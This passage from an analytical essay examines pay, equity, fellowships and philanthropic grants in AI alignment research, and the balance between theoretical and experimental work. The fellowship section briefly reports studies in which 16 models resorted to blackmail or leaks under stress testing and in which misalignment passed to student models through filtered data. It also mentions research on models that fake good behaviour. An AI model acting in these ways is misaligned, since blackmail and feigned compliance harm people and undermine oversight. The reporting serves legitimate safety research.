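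But she keeps the vested options, which are worth another $3.9 million. Someone with that much money may care much less about her next salary, so the rise in the share price could also let her afford to do theory. She would have to wait for most of the money. If the 10% limit applies to her vested options, she could have raised about $386,000 before tax on the first day. IBTimes UK reports that eligible holders may transfer a further 35% after the company releases its 2026 results.

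If a colleague joins after the listing and Anthropic gives him RSUs worth the same $406,000 at $111.50 a share, he gets about 3,600 shares. They lose half their value if the share price halves, and the price would have to rise 27-fold for him to do as well as she has. Two researchers with the same salary, and with grants of equal value on the day they signed, can therefore have very different reasons to stay.

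### The $1.5 million average

The most widely repeated figure for lab pay is an average of $1.5 million in stock per OpenAI employee in 2025. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, credits the figure to the Wall Street Journal and gives a workforce of about 4,000. Quartz traces it to financial projections that OpenAI shared with investors and the Journal first reported, so every later article relies on a single set of company projections.

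The figures are at least consistent. Average stock pay of $1.5 million for 4,000 employees totals $6 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* reports that stock pay equals 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue, which implies revenue of about $13 billion. The usual share at 18 technology companies was about 6%.

The average could overstate or understate what a safety researcher earns. A few enormous packages can raise it well above what most people get. If 50 of the 4,000 received $30 million each, the remaining 3,950 would average about $1.14 million. But most of OpenAI's staff may not be researchers. OpenAI recently listed 785 vacancies, and more than 40 were for account directors, mostly in sales. If sales and support staff get much less stock than researchers, a typical researcher could receive more than $1.5 million. The average alone doesn't show which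 effect is larger.

Anthropic's filing gives a similar figure with a different fault. In the third quarter of 2026 the company spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 staff, or $322,000 each, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. Nearly two-thirds of that was stock, or about $830,000 per person over a full year. TechRadar warns that the total probably far overstates the average worker's pay, since it includes benefits and payroll taxes. But it also omits the cost of Anthropic's restricted stock units, which NDTV Profit explains the company would count only once it had listed. If it had listed at the end of June, it would have had to record $2.9 billion for them.

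Epoch AI roughly estimated that pay ranges from about $50,000 a year for a postdoc to over $30 million for the most sought-after lab researchers, with most lab researchers earning around a million dollars. It based the million-dollar figure on two mid-level grades at OpenAI, using pay that employees reported on the website Levels.fyi. Reporting is voluntary, and the estimate does not separate alignment researchers from those who work on making models more capable.

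A venture capitalist quoted by Fore estimates that research scientists at a late-stage start-up can get stock grants of $2–4 million, or $500,000 to $1 million a year if they vest over four years. Adding a salary from the adverts brings the total to between $750,000 and $1.5 million, in line with Epoch AI's figure. About $1 million a year is therefore a reasonable guess for an experienced alignment researcher at a lab in early 2026, with perhaps a third to a half of it in salary, though none of these sources covers alignment teams specifically.

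### What nonprofits pay

US nonprofits must file a yearly tax return, Form 990, that discloses the pay of their officers, directors and best-paid employees. Ryan Kidd collected the 2019 to 2023 figures for AI safety and effective altruism organisations for a pay review at MATS, which trains alignment researchers. The most common pay in 2023 was about $178,000.

That is $72,000 below the lowest salary in the labs' adverts and $322,000 below the highest. But the figures are hard to compare. The tax returns cover leaders as well as researchers and leave out many people who earn under $100,000, so ordinary nonprofit researchers may have earned less than $178,000. The returns are also three years older than the adverts, and nonprofit pay has probably risen since. Kidd left out OpenAI's nonprofit because its best-paid staff almost certainly worked for the company. He included the foundation then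 called Open Philanthropy, although he thought its best-paid staff were probably on the payroll of a separate company that files no such return.

Pay also varied a lot between nonprofits. Kidd found that organisations of similar size, such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, paid different amounts for equivalent roles. He suspected the main reason was how much money each had raised, though inconsistent pay policies might also play a part. Overall, he considered people at these organisations "highly compensated". They are by the standards of the charitable sector, and a theorist who gets $178,000 may feel no need to look elsewhere, but the gap between nonprofit and lab pay matters to people who could get an offer from a lab.

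METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of frontier models, says it must compete directly with the labs for staff. It needs people who know frontier research well because it checks the labs' arguments that their models are safe, and those arguments increasingly depend on details of how the models were trained. METR names hiring as the main limit on its work and says that a shortage of funds limits hiring "to some degree", given how fast lab pay is rising. It wrote this in an appeal for donations, so it had reason to stress its need for money, but the claim is modest and matches what the adverts and tax returns suggest.

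Coefficient Giving has responded by encouraging grantees to budget for higher salaries and by making some grants large enough to pay for them. Redwood Research, known for experiments on whether models fake good behaviour and how to control untrustworthy ones, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. Spent entirely on salaries, $70 million would pay 87 people $400,000 a year for that period. A well-funded nonprofit can therefore match the salaries in the labs' adverts. But it has no shares to give, so it would have to match the labs' equity in cash. If that brought total pay to $1 million a year per person, the same grant would cover only 35 people.

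Higher salaries at METR and Redwood Research would do little for theoretical research, and might even draw people away from it, because both organisations mainly run experiments. A researcher who turned down a lab because she did not want to work for an AI company may accept an experimental job at a nonprofit that pays nearly as well. Donors who want to restore the balance between experiments and theory would need to raise pay at theory groups too, or do so there first.

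### Whether labs pay extra for experiments

In all six adverts, the lab wants someone to run experiments, and theory is never the main work. Anthropic is the most explicit. It describes AI research as "an empirical science", prefers people who would rather work on fast-moving group projects than long solo efforts, and looks for some experience of empirical AI research. It interviews candidates in Python. A mathematician who has spent five years working alone on theory would meet few of these criteria.

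A few of the labs' topics and jobs are closer to conceptual work. Anthropic's list of topics includes the moral status of AI models, which experiments alone could not settle. OpenAI wants "mathematical rigor" from candidates for its Alignment Science post and mentions mathematics contests as a sign of ability, but it expects them to turn vague questions into experiments with measurable results. OpenAI says its oversight team studies long-term questions about how people can supervise and correct increasingly intelligent systems. Projects there typically last three to six months, which is short for theoretical work.

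Six adverts are a small sample. One advert can fill many posts, and labs also hire people they already know without advertising. The sample also leaves out Google DeepMind, home to the Causal Incentives Working Group, one of the few theory groups at a lab. So the count only shows what Anthropic and OpenAI look for when they recruit openly, and their alignment teams may still include theorists.

Alignment work at these labs pays well, and the openings are for experimenters. We don't know whether the labs would pay a theorist less, because there are no theory posts to compare. Running experiments isn't enough to earn lab-level pay, since METR runs them too and has trouble recruiting. The labs seem to pay for people who can train and test large models, who work on the labs' own systems, and whose results may improve products worth billions.

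That could still raise experimenters' pay elsewhere. A nonprofit experimenter with an offer from a lab can ask for a raise, while a colleague who only does theory may have nothing to bargain with. One would therefore expect nonprofits to pay experimenters more than equally able theorists. Kidd's figures can't be used to test this, because tax returns list job titles but not research topics. Comparing a theory group such as the Alignment Research Center with Redwood Research wouldn't settle it either, because a pay gap between two organisations may only reflect how much money each has. Redwood Research and FAR.AI, for example, paid differently for equivalent roles even though both mainly run experiments. A better test would compare theorists and experimenters within one organisation that employs both, such as Resolution.

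Theorists may have more bargaining power than this suggests. Someone who does well in mathematics contests is attractive to OpenAI even if she has never trained a large model, and she might learn to do so within a year. Her nonprofit would then have to pay her as if she had a lab offer, because she could soon get one. How much more experimenters earn than theorists outside the labs depends on how hard it is for theorists to learn the skills to move into experimental work, which can't be determined from salaries alone.

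Pay data can't show that money caused anyone's choice of topic. Pay records look the same whether a researcher joined a lab for the money or for its computing power and unreleased models. They also leave out offers that people turned down. If a theorist declined $1 million from a lab and earned $178,000 elsewhere, her tax return would show only the $178,000.

Anthropic's listing may offer a partial test of whether equity retains researchers, because it made unvested options far more valuable for existing employees, for reasons unrelated to their research topics. If long-serving alignment researchers now leave for theory less often than recent hires with similar interests, equity is probably keeping them there. That would still be weak evidence about why they joined, since new recruits receive shares at the new, higher price.

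## What the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships record

Fellowships fund researchers earlier than permanent jobs do, often before they have done any alignment work. Anthropic and OpenAI each run one, and the published terms show what kind of research they fund and roughly how much it costs.

Anthropic planned its six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, each of whom would write a paper as first or joint first author. The company mainly wanted mid-career technical professionals who were interested in AI safety but unsure how to move into it. Its researchers had finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year.

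The fellowship has since become shorter and much larger. Fellows now stay for four months, and Anthropic takes several cohorts a year. The second cohort had 32 members, according to Virginia Tech's *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* (2025). Anthropic says in its call for a cohort starting in January 2027 that it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. It pays each fellow $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 a month for computing.

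If the first cohort was as small as planned, about 155 of the 200 fellows joined after the second. Their four-month fellowships add up to roughly 50 years of full-time work, most of it within about a year. The 2025 survey of the field counted only 85 full-time safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. But some of the fellows' work may not be alignment research. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) lists five workstreams, including machine-learning systems and economics as well as safety, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 200 were in each.

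### How fellows get their topics

Most of the narrowing toward empirical work happens before a fellow arrives. For its May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic advertised for people who were keen to move into full-time empirical safety research and would be interested in a job at the company. Applicants had to be fluent in Python and go through technical assessments and interviews. A researcher who wanted to spend the four months working on a proof would have had little reason to apply.

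Anthropic's researchers then pitch project ideas to the new fellows. Each fellow picks one and develops it with the mentor who proposed it. The project has to be empirical and fit Anthropic's research priorities, and it should lead to something public, usually a paper.

Fellows have some choice of project. One might choose between testing whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one and looking for signs of deception inside a network, but both would be experiments. The programme doesn't invite theory proposals, so no manager has to reject any, and there is no record of how many researchers would have sought funding for theory. A foundation that published an open call and then rejected the theorists would have that record in their proposals.

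Model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral weight, is probably the most philosophical research area offered. Even there, Anthropic includes work on evaluations and ways to reduce possible harm alongside the general question.

### Two projects that fellows completed

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and their colleagues studied *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up another's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits. They had a "teacher" model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those numbers, and it came to prefer owls too. Misalignment spread in the same way, and rigorous filtering of the data did not stop it. According to Anthropic, the effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same base model, the network that developers start from before further training.

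This matters because developers often train new models on text that older models wrote. A hidden flaw in the older model might pass to the new one even if developers removed every suspicious sentence. This result would have been hard to establish by argument alone, and a failed replication would overturn it, so the project is empirical by the rough test given earlier. A theorist might still try to explain why the shared base model matters, and a good explanation could predict where else the effect will occur.

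In the other project, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski worked with two Anthropic mentors on open-source software for tracing *circuits*, the chains of internal steps by which a model reaches an answer. The software draws an attribution graph, a partial map of the features inside the model that contributed to a particular output. Researchers can annotate the graph, change the value of a feature and see whether the output changes.

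Suppose someone asks a model which language people speak in the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The graph might show a feature for the tower activating one for France, which leads to the answer "French". This is only a hypothesis about how the model got there, which a researcher could test by suppressing the feature for France and turning up one for Japan. If the model then answers "Japanese", the hypothesis gains support, but if it still answers "French", the graph is probably missing something.

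The circuit tools are open to anyone working with the models they support, and the owl experiment has lessons for anyone who trains models. Other fellows did work of more direct use to Anthropic. One developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) after seeing only a handful of attacks, and Anthropic made it a key part of the safeguards on its more dangerous models. Fellows also built AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain), and they ran the stress test in which 16 models resorted to blackmail or leaks.

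The jailbreak project fits the economic prediction that companies pay for research close to their products. The circuit tools fit it less well, because competitors can use them too. Anthropic chose which examples to advertise, so they are better evidence of what kinds of work fellows do than of how common each kind is.

### Papers and job offers

Anthropic has published two pairs of outcome figures that measure different things, so the lower figures in the later pair don't by themselves show that the programme got worse as it grew. In the advert for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic reported that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer. In the later call, it reported that over 65% had published work and over 35% had joined the company.

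The first job figure counts offers, and the second counts people who took a job. Both statements would be true of the same 100 fellows if 42 got offers and 36 of them accepted.

The papers present a similar problem. A fellow can publish a paper months after writing it, and in a fast-growing programme many fellows have only recently finished or are still at work. Suppose 80% of fellows eventually publish, but 40 of the 200 haven't finished their projects. If 80% of the other 160 have already published, that is 128 people, or 64% of the total, even though the programme is as productive as before.

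The earlier percentages may also come from a single small group. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, which reproduces the programme's terms for graduate students, attributes the 80% to "one of our earlier cohorts", and Rumage attributes it to the first. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial copy of an older programme page, also attributes the 40% to the first cohort. If that cohort had 15 fellows, 13 papers and seven job offers would have been enough to support both claims, and one fellow more or fewer would have changed either figure by almost seven percentage points. The later publication figure covers at least 130 people who published, so it is a much better guide to what the programme usually produces.

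Rumage reports that between 25% and 50% of fellows in previous cohorts got an offer. The variation could be due to chance, the strength of each cohort or how many people Anthropic wanted to hire at the time. Two figures from different dates aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

A third or more of past fellows have gone on to work at Anthropic, a high rate that directly connects the company's training to its hiring. Anthropic says it has helped many more into full-time safety work at other organisations, but doesn't say how many or where. Those fellows may affect the balance between experiments and theory as much as the ones Anthropic hired, if they bring experimental habits to donor-funded jobs.

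### What the fellowship costs

Four months is a little over 17 weeks, so the stipend comes to about $67,000 per fellow. Computing adds $60,000, for a total of about $127,000. At these rates, 200 fellows cost roughly $25 million.

Anthropic's actual spending may have been higher or lower than this total. The first cohort was supposed to stay for six months, and fellows may not use their whole computing budget. The total also leaves out benefits, office space, recruitment and the mentors' time. If a mentor costs Anthropic $1 million a year in total and spends five hours a week on each fellow (both figures are assumptions), supervision adds about $42,000 per fellow, or $8 million for all 200.

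Even $33 million is modest next to recent philanthropic grants. Redwood Research alone is due to receive more than twice that over two years. If the fellowship has greatly influenced what the field studies, the career stage at which it reaches people is probably a bigger reason than the amount Anthropic spends on it.

Unlike a foundation, a lab also gains recruits from a fellowship. If 35% of fellows join Anthropic, it spends about $363,000 on stipends and computing for each eventual hire. That is close to the lowest annual salary in its alignment advert, and the company also gets to watch each hire do research for four months and benefits from the other fellows' work. The programme might therefore be worth its cost as recruitment alone, which would give Anthropic reason to continue it even if donors paid for so much training elsewhere that the field no longer needed Anthropic's.

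The stipend is generous for a fellowship that requires no publications or previous experience in machine learning. Over a full year it would come to about $200,000, more than the most common pay in the nonprofit tax returns for 2023.

### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI (2026) announced its own fellowship, also a pilot, in April 2026, to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Priority areas include safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, oversight of AI agents and severe forms of misuse. OpenAI particularly wants "empirically grounded" projects that are technically sound and useful to other researchers. This is only a preference, so theorists could apply, though perhaps with little chance of being selected. Each fellow must produce a substantial output by the end, such as a paper, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) or a dataset.

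OpenAI gave the stipend amount only in its application form. Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026) reports it as $3,850 a week, with up to $15,000 a month for computing, both the same as Anthropic's rates. Over the programme, these come to about $80,000 in stipend and $71,000 in computing, or around $150,000 per fellow.

The two programmes' pay may match partly because both work with Constellation, a nonprofit research centre in Berkeley. Constellation manages applications and interviews for Anthropic and provides a workspace for fellows from both companies. Since the pay is nearly identical and the workspace is in the same building, an applicant would probably choose between the programmes based on mentors, projects and the prospect of a job.

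Fellows at OpenAI get credits for its public models but no access to its internal systems, so they can't study unreleased models or look at how the company trained them. Anthropic's safety fellows work mainly with open-source models and services that anyone can pay to use. This removes one of the labs' advantages over other employers. Fellows could do much of the same work at a nonprofit if it had the same computing budget and could find mentors as good.

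OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a list of its first fellows or their projects, so the fellowship is so far evidence only of what the company wants from newcomers.

The timing of the announcement drew criticism. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that it came hours after *The New Yorker* reported that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams. OpenAI had also disbanded a third team, Mission Alignment, that February. The Next Web describes the fellowship as directing outsiders towards safety questions at arm's length instead of rebuilding the company's own teams. If fellows are replacing permanent staff, the programme adds less alignment research than its budget implies. But OpenAI was also advertising for permanent alignment researchers in 2026, which suggests that fellows were not replacing them entirely.

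Other large companies are harder to assess. Google and Google DeepMind place students and fellows on research teams for several months, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026), and some of these placements involve safety. But the programmes cover many AI topics and aren't always labelled as alignment, so an outsider can't easily tell how many participants do alignment research.

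### A fellowship for philosophers

Anthropic has recently begun to recruit people who work mainly by argument. Its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* advertises a four-month post from January 2027 for researchers in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. The post pays $100,000–167,000, 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as the safety fellowship, and includes access to frontier models and internal tools. Applicants must have a doctorate, be finishing one, or have equivalent research experience.

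Despite its name, Anthropic's conceptual reasoning fellowship mostly involves evaluating and improving the reasoning of Claude, the company's main AI model, rather than conceptual alignment research. A philosopher might write difficult cases that call for ethical judgement, while an economist might write modelling problems with known answers. Fellows also design tests and training tasks for models. A sister programme for scientists has run a pilot with more than 20 fellows. Anthropic says their evaluations and datasets now inform Claude's training, according to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*.

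Anthropic mentions AI safety among the subjects that need expert judgement, and it wants fellows to use Claude to make progress on open problems in their own fields, so a philosopher might still pick a problem in alignment theory. The programme could also help conceptual work indirectly if better philosophical reasoning in Claude eventually speeds up alignment theory. For now, though, it gives philosophers who are good enough to work on alignment theory a new opportunity to be paid well for spending four months helping to train a model instead.

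### How MATS and Astra compare

Nonprofits also train newcomers, so comparing their programmes with the lab fellowships shows which features are peculiar to labs. MATS advertised a ten-week programme for autumn 2026 with a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. Its mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as from nonprofits such as Redwood Research. Fellows in Constellation's five-month Astra programme receive $8,400 a month, and Constellation budgets about $15,000 a month in computing for each fellow who does empirical research.

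| Programme | Length | Stipend per fellow | Computing per fellow | Kinds of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $67,000 | $60,000 | Empirical |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | $80,000 | Up to $71,000 | Preferably empirical |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $11,500, plus living costs | $18,500 | Empirical, theory, policy and others |
| Astra | 5 months | $42,000 | $75,000 for empirical fellows | Empirical, strategy and governance |

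The labs pay more per month than either nonprofit. MATS's stipend works out to about $1,150 a week, less than a third of what Anthropic pays, though MATS also provides meals and free housing in Berkeley or London. Even if these were worth $4,000 a month, a MATS fellow would receive the equivalent of $9,000 a month, compared with nearly $17,000 at Anthropic.

Unlike the labs' fellowships, MATS includes theory among its research streams for the Winter 2026 cohort, alongside empirical work, forecasting and policy. Its programme is shorter than either lab's, so fellowship length alone can't explain why Anthropic offers only empirical projects. Perhaps MATS is content for fellows in a theory stream to learn how to work on a problem without solving it in ten weeks.

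But many MATS fellows work on topics that labs have chosen. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* describes a stream led by the company's researchers, with projects in areas such as AI control and interpretability. Most fellows in that stream work with one or two mentors on a project that fits the mentors' existing research. MATS would be recorded as the funder of such a project, even though OpenAI at least partly chose the question. Treating nonprofit fellowships as purely philanthropic would therefore understate the labs' influence.

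The Astra Fellowship has an empirical stream and a strategy and governance stream, according to bruce's Effective Altruism Forum post *Astra Fellowship apply by May 3rd*. It has no theory stream, although it is run by a nonprofit, Constellation. Constellation may expect its fellows to look for jobs and know that most openings are in experiments, in which case the labs' hiring has influenced it indirectly. Or its staff may simply think experiments are more useful. The same post reports that 80% of Astra's first cohort went on to full-time AI safety jobs. That figure counts jobs at any employer, so it can't be compared with the 35% who joined Anthropic.

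For a modest sum, a donor could fund a theory fellowship that matches much of the labs' package. Theorists need little computing, so 30 fellows on Anthropic's stipend would cost about $2 million for four months. In the earlier example with evenly spread preferences, keeping 30 theorists by raising everyone's salary cost $21 million a year. This comparison makes the fellowship look better than it is, because it lasts only four months and produces beginners. The fellowship also needs people who can teach theory, and they may be harder to find than the money. And while a lab can hire the fellows it likes, a donor would have to fund any jobs it promised them.

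### What fellows would have studied otherwise

The labs' outcome figures cover only people who were admitted. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published a comparison with applicants who weren't, or any record of what fellows would have worked on without the programme. The fellows' papers can't be used to work out how many people the fellowships drew away from theory. For Anthropic's 200 fellows, the number would be 20 if one in ten would otherwise have gone into theory, but it could also be zero.

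The little that is known about the fellows' backgrounds is mixed evidence on whether the fellowships drew people away from theoretical work. Anthropic designed the pilot for people who had not yet found a way into the field and might otherwise have stayed outside it. But it also mentions successful fellows from mathematics and physics, some of whom might have made good theorists. Bilgehan Sel, a doctoral student who joined the second cohort, had already been discussing "abstract AI safety concepts" with his adviser at Virginia Tech. The adviser praised the way he refined such ideas with empirical results, which suggests he would have run experiments at the university too.

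Reviewers' scores would show which applicants barely got in and which barely missed, so the comparison suggested earlier for lab posts could also be made for fellowships. Constellation may be best placed to arrange this, since it manages Anthropic's applications, works with OpenAI's applicants and runs Astra. MATS lets people apply to more than one track, so it could also check whether, among applicants willing to do either theory or experiments, the track they ended up in predicted their later work.

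Small cohorts would make the results uncertain. If 4 of 40 people who barely got in later did theory, compared with 10 of 40 who barely missed, the difference would be large but could still be due to chance. Researchers would have to combine several cohorts and wait for careers to develop.

It would be easier to ask applicants, before they hear the decision, what they expect to do if rejected. Their answers would be imperfect, because people are often wrong about their own plans and may try to sound committed. But if hardly anyone said they would work on theory, the fellowship would probably be adding experimenters to the field and not taking them from theory.

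Even that would miss people who had already trained for experimental work because they expected openings in it. To detect an effect on them, researchers would have to survey students who had not yet chosen what to train for, including many who never apply.

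## What philanthropic grants have paid for

A theory fellowship for 30 people would cost about $2 million, a small expense for Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training programmes, events and other ways of bringing people in) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected them to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. If donors have paid for little theory since 2025, lack of money is unlikely to be the reason.

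### How much donors give

The grants in Coefficient Giving's public database don't add up to the $351 million it announced. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest by a small grantmaking platform, counts $324.3 million for 2025 in the Navigating Transformative AI fund. Adding a second fund, for global catastrophic risks, brings the total to $409.3 million. The announced figure covers technical safety, security and field-building, while the two funds group grants differently and probably include some policy work.

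Grants also appear in the database late. At the start of November 2026, it listed about $287 million for the year across both funds, less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in August. Coefficient Giving adds grants with earlier dates and sometimes seems to move grants between categories. The second fund's total for 2025 fell by $12 million in one two-week period.

The grants missing from Coefficient Giving's database matter more than the totals for judging the balance between theory and experiments. That month, the database did not yet list the funder's $160 million grant to Resolution, the nonprofit that combines theory with experiments, or $10 million for a mathematics institute, so a count of theory grants would have missed both.

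Other donors are much smaller. Apart from Coefficient Giving's totals, the figures below come from Manifund, which warns that many of its numbers are best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected | Funds technical safety, security and field-building |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | $200 million target | Mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give |
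| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly funds work on existential risk from AI |
| Lightcone Commons | Not yet open | About $45 million expected | Pools several donors' money and pays part-time evaluators |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2 million | Closed in August | Made small grants to individuals and new projects |

These rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main funders, also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons.

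Much AI safety philanthropy pays for work other than alignment research. Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's original donor, prioritizes restrictions on AI, such as liability laws, speed limits and off-switches, alongside some technical work. A total for "AI safety philanthropy" therefore overstates what donors spend on alignment experiments or theory.

*A qualitative case for LTFF*, an appeal for donations to the far smaller Long-Term Future Fund, lists among the fund's purposes supporting early-stage technical researchers outside the major labs and balancing the influence of AI companies. Larger funders mostly don't do this. The appeal estimates that $1 million pays for about ten person-years of work. At that rate, the $5–6 million the fund gave away each year through 2024 supported 50 to 60 person-years annually, compared with only about 12 in 2025. A successor, the Transformative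 AI Fund, started with around $0.9 million and was still raising money in November 2026.

### Evaluations in 2024

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024), a LessWrong post, sorts the AI grants listed by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) by research area, leaving out policy grants. Technical grants recorded for 2024 came to $28 million, and 68% of that, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what models can do and how they behave.

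Most of these grants were related to Open Philanthropy's own call for proposals on language-model benchmarks, so the concentration reflects the donor's priorities as well as what researchers wanted to work on that year.

Excluding evaluations, the author counted $62.1 million in grants in 2022 and $43.4 million in 2023, and projected $10.8 million for 2024, a drop of 83% in two years. These grants covered interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and robustness as well as theory, so experimental alignment research lost funding too. Evaluations are empirical, but finding a dangerous ability in a model doesn't make the model safer. The author worried that the field would learn how dangerous systems emerge without stopping anyone from building them.

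The 68% figure is a rough estimate, because the author spent a few hours on the work, classified most grants by their names alone and expected some errors. The author also counted the grants before the end of the year, and Open Philanthropy publishes some grants months after making them. The $28 million is only a sixth of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving now reports for 2024, because the larger total also includes security, field-building and grants published later. Evaluations therefore account for at least 11% of that year's commitments, but the exact share isn't known outside the organisation.

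### The 2025 call for proposals

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in 21 research areas. A star marked the areas the funder was most eager to support, and a dagger marked those where proposals would face a high bar. Open Philanthropy advised applicants who could work in other areas to avoid the ones marked with a dagger.

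Two areas are clearly conceptual. One is the theoretical study of *inductive biases*, the tendencies that lead training to one solution when several fit the data equally well. A model trained to give honest answers might become honest, or it might learn to seem honest when someone is checking. Both would score the same in training, and a good theory would help researchers predict which is more likely. The other area is "conceptual clarity" about risks from powerful AI, which includes critiques of research agendas and work on the nature of agency.

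Open Philanthropy also invited work in two more areas that are partly theoretical. The first, "new moonshots", covered entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, whatever their method. The second was estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour from a model's internal workings. If a model misbehaves once in 10 million conversations, a test of 100,000 conversations has a 99% chance of finding nothing, yet a company that runs a billion conversations should expect about 100 failures. Researchers would need mathematics to estimate such a small probability, and could check their methods on more common behaviour that they can also measure by sampling.

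| Kind of area | Number | Starred | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly experimental | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Conceptual or partly conceptual | 4 | 1 | 2 |

By this count, 10% of the areas were conceptual, or 19% if the two mixed ones are included. Open Philanthropy favoured experiments even more in the areas it starred, which included seven of the 17 experimental areas and neither of the clearly conceptual ones. The only starred area with much theory in it was estimating rare misbehaviour, which Open Philanthropy recommended to people with strong theoretical backgrounds.

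Open Philanthropy (2025) gave its reasons in a longer guide to the same areas. It wrote that, wherever possible, thorough experiments are a more sensible way to answer questions about today's models than mathematics or theorising. It set a high bar for the conceptual clarity area because such work historically had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and because the funder might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from ones that missed the point.

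The funder steered theorists who applied anyway toward experiments. Work on inductive biases could not rely heavily on assumptions that fail in realistic settings, and researchers were supposed to check that real neural networks didn't commonly violate their claims. For research on agency, the funder preferred proposals with some connection to experiments.

Open Philanthropy did see value in theory. In the same call, it argued that many current safety techniques would probably break down once AI became much more capable than people, and that a lasting solution seemed to require a more principled theory of how AI systems behave. It said experiments alone can't answer some questions, such as those that would require searching every possible input. It also offered grants of three to six months to plan a moonshot. Its doubts were mostly about whether anyone had a good enough proposal, and whether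 its staff would recognise one.

The number of research areas is a poor guide to how the money was divided, because grants could range from $50,000 to $5 million. One large theory grant could have exceeded the total for dozens of small experimental ones. Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published a breakdown of what the call funded.

Individual grants from that year funded both kinds of work. In May 2025 the funder recommended $1.65 million over three years for Scott Aaronson's research at the University of Texas on AI safety and computational complexity, the mathematics of how much computation a problem requires. The amount comes from Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin — Research on AI Safety*, a copy of the funder's grant record. For empirical work, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports 2025 commitments to FAR.AI from Coefficient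 Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 and to start fellowships for more than 20 people a year.

### How much of the 2026 money is for theory

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is now the $160 million for Resolution, which does a good deal of theory. With the $10 million for the mathematics institute, the total is $170 million, or 17% of $1 billion. These two grants could contribute at most that much to conceptual work, and the real amount is almost certainly lower.

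According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million is certain. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. Resolution will spend some of the money on experiments and computing, and a small part on grants to other groups. If Resolution receives only the $108 million, and we assume it spends half of that on theory, the two grants provide $64 million for conceptual work, or 6.4% of $1 billion. The percentage is lower still if Coefficient Giving's total for the year is well above $1 billion.

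The mathematics institute is also hard to classify. Its scientific director, Jacob Tsimerman, won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and has taken leave from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with people who develop the most advanced models. Some of these professors may return home and prove theorems about AI, but others may decide to run experiments at a lab, in which case a grant for mathematicians will have added to the research that lab salaries fund.

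Coefficient Giving's other $830 million also pays for some conceptual work, for instance through academics like Aaronson and the theory streams at MATS. If 5% of that money went to conceptual work, it would add about $42 million, or four percentage points. The 17% is therefore an upper limit for Resolution and the institute, but not for conceptual work as a whole.

The $1 billion also includes security and field-building, which are neither theory nor experiments. If half of the total went directly to technical research (again an assumption), the $64 million estimate would be 13% of the research money instead of 6.4%. Depending on what is counted, a share between 6% and about 20% is defensible for 2026, and a narrower definition of research could raise it further.

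Redwood Research will get more than $70 million for its mainly experimental work. To spend as much on theory, Resolution would have to devote about 65% of the $108 million to it, or 44% of the full $160 million. So even Coefficient Giving's record grant may provide less for theory than its grant to Redwood Research provides for experiments. Coefficient Giving's $68 million for Epoch AI over three years mostly pays for data, benchmarks and economic research, so it counts as funding for neither theory nor experiments.

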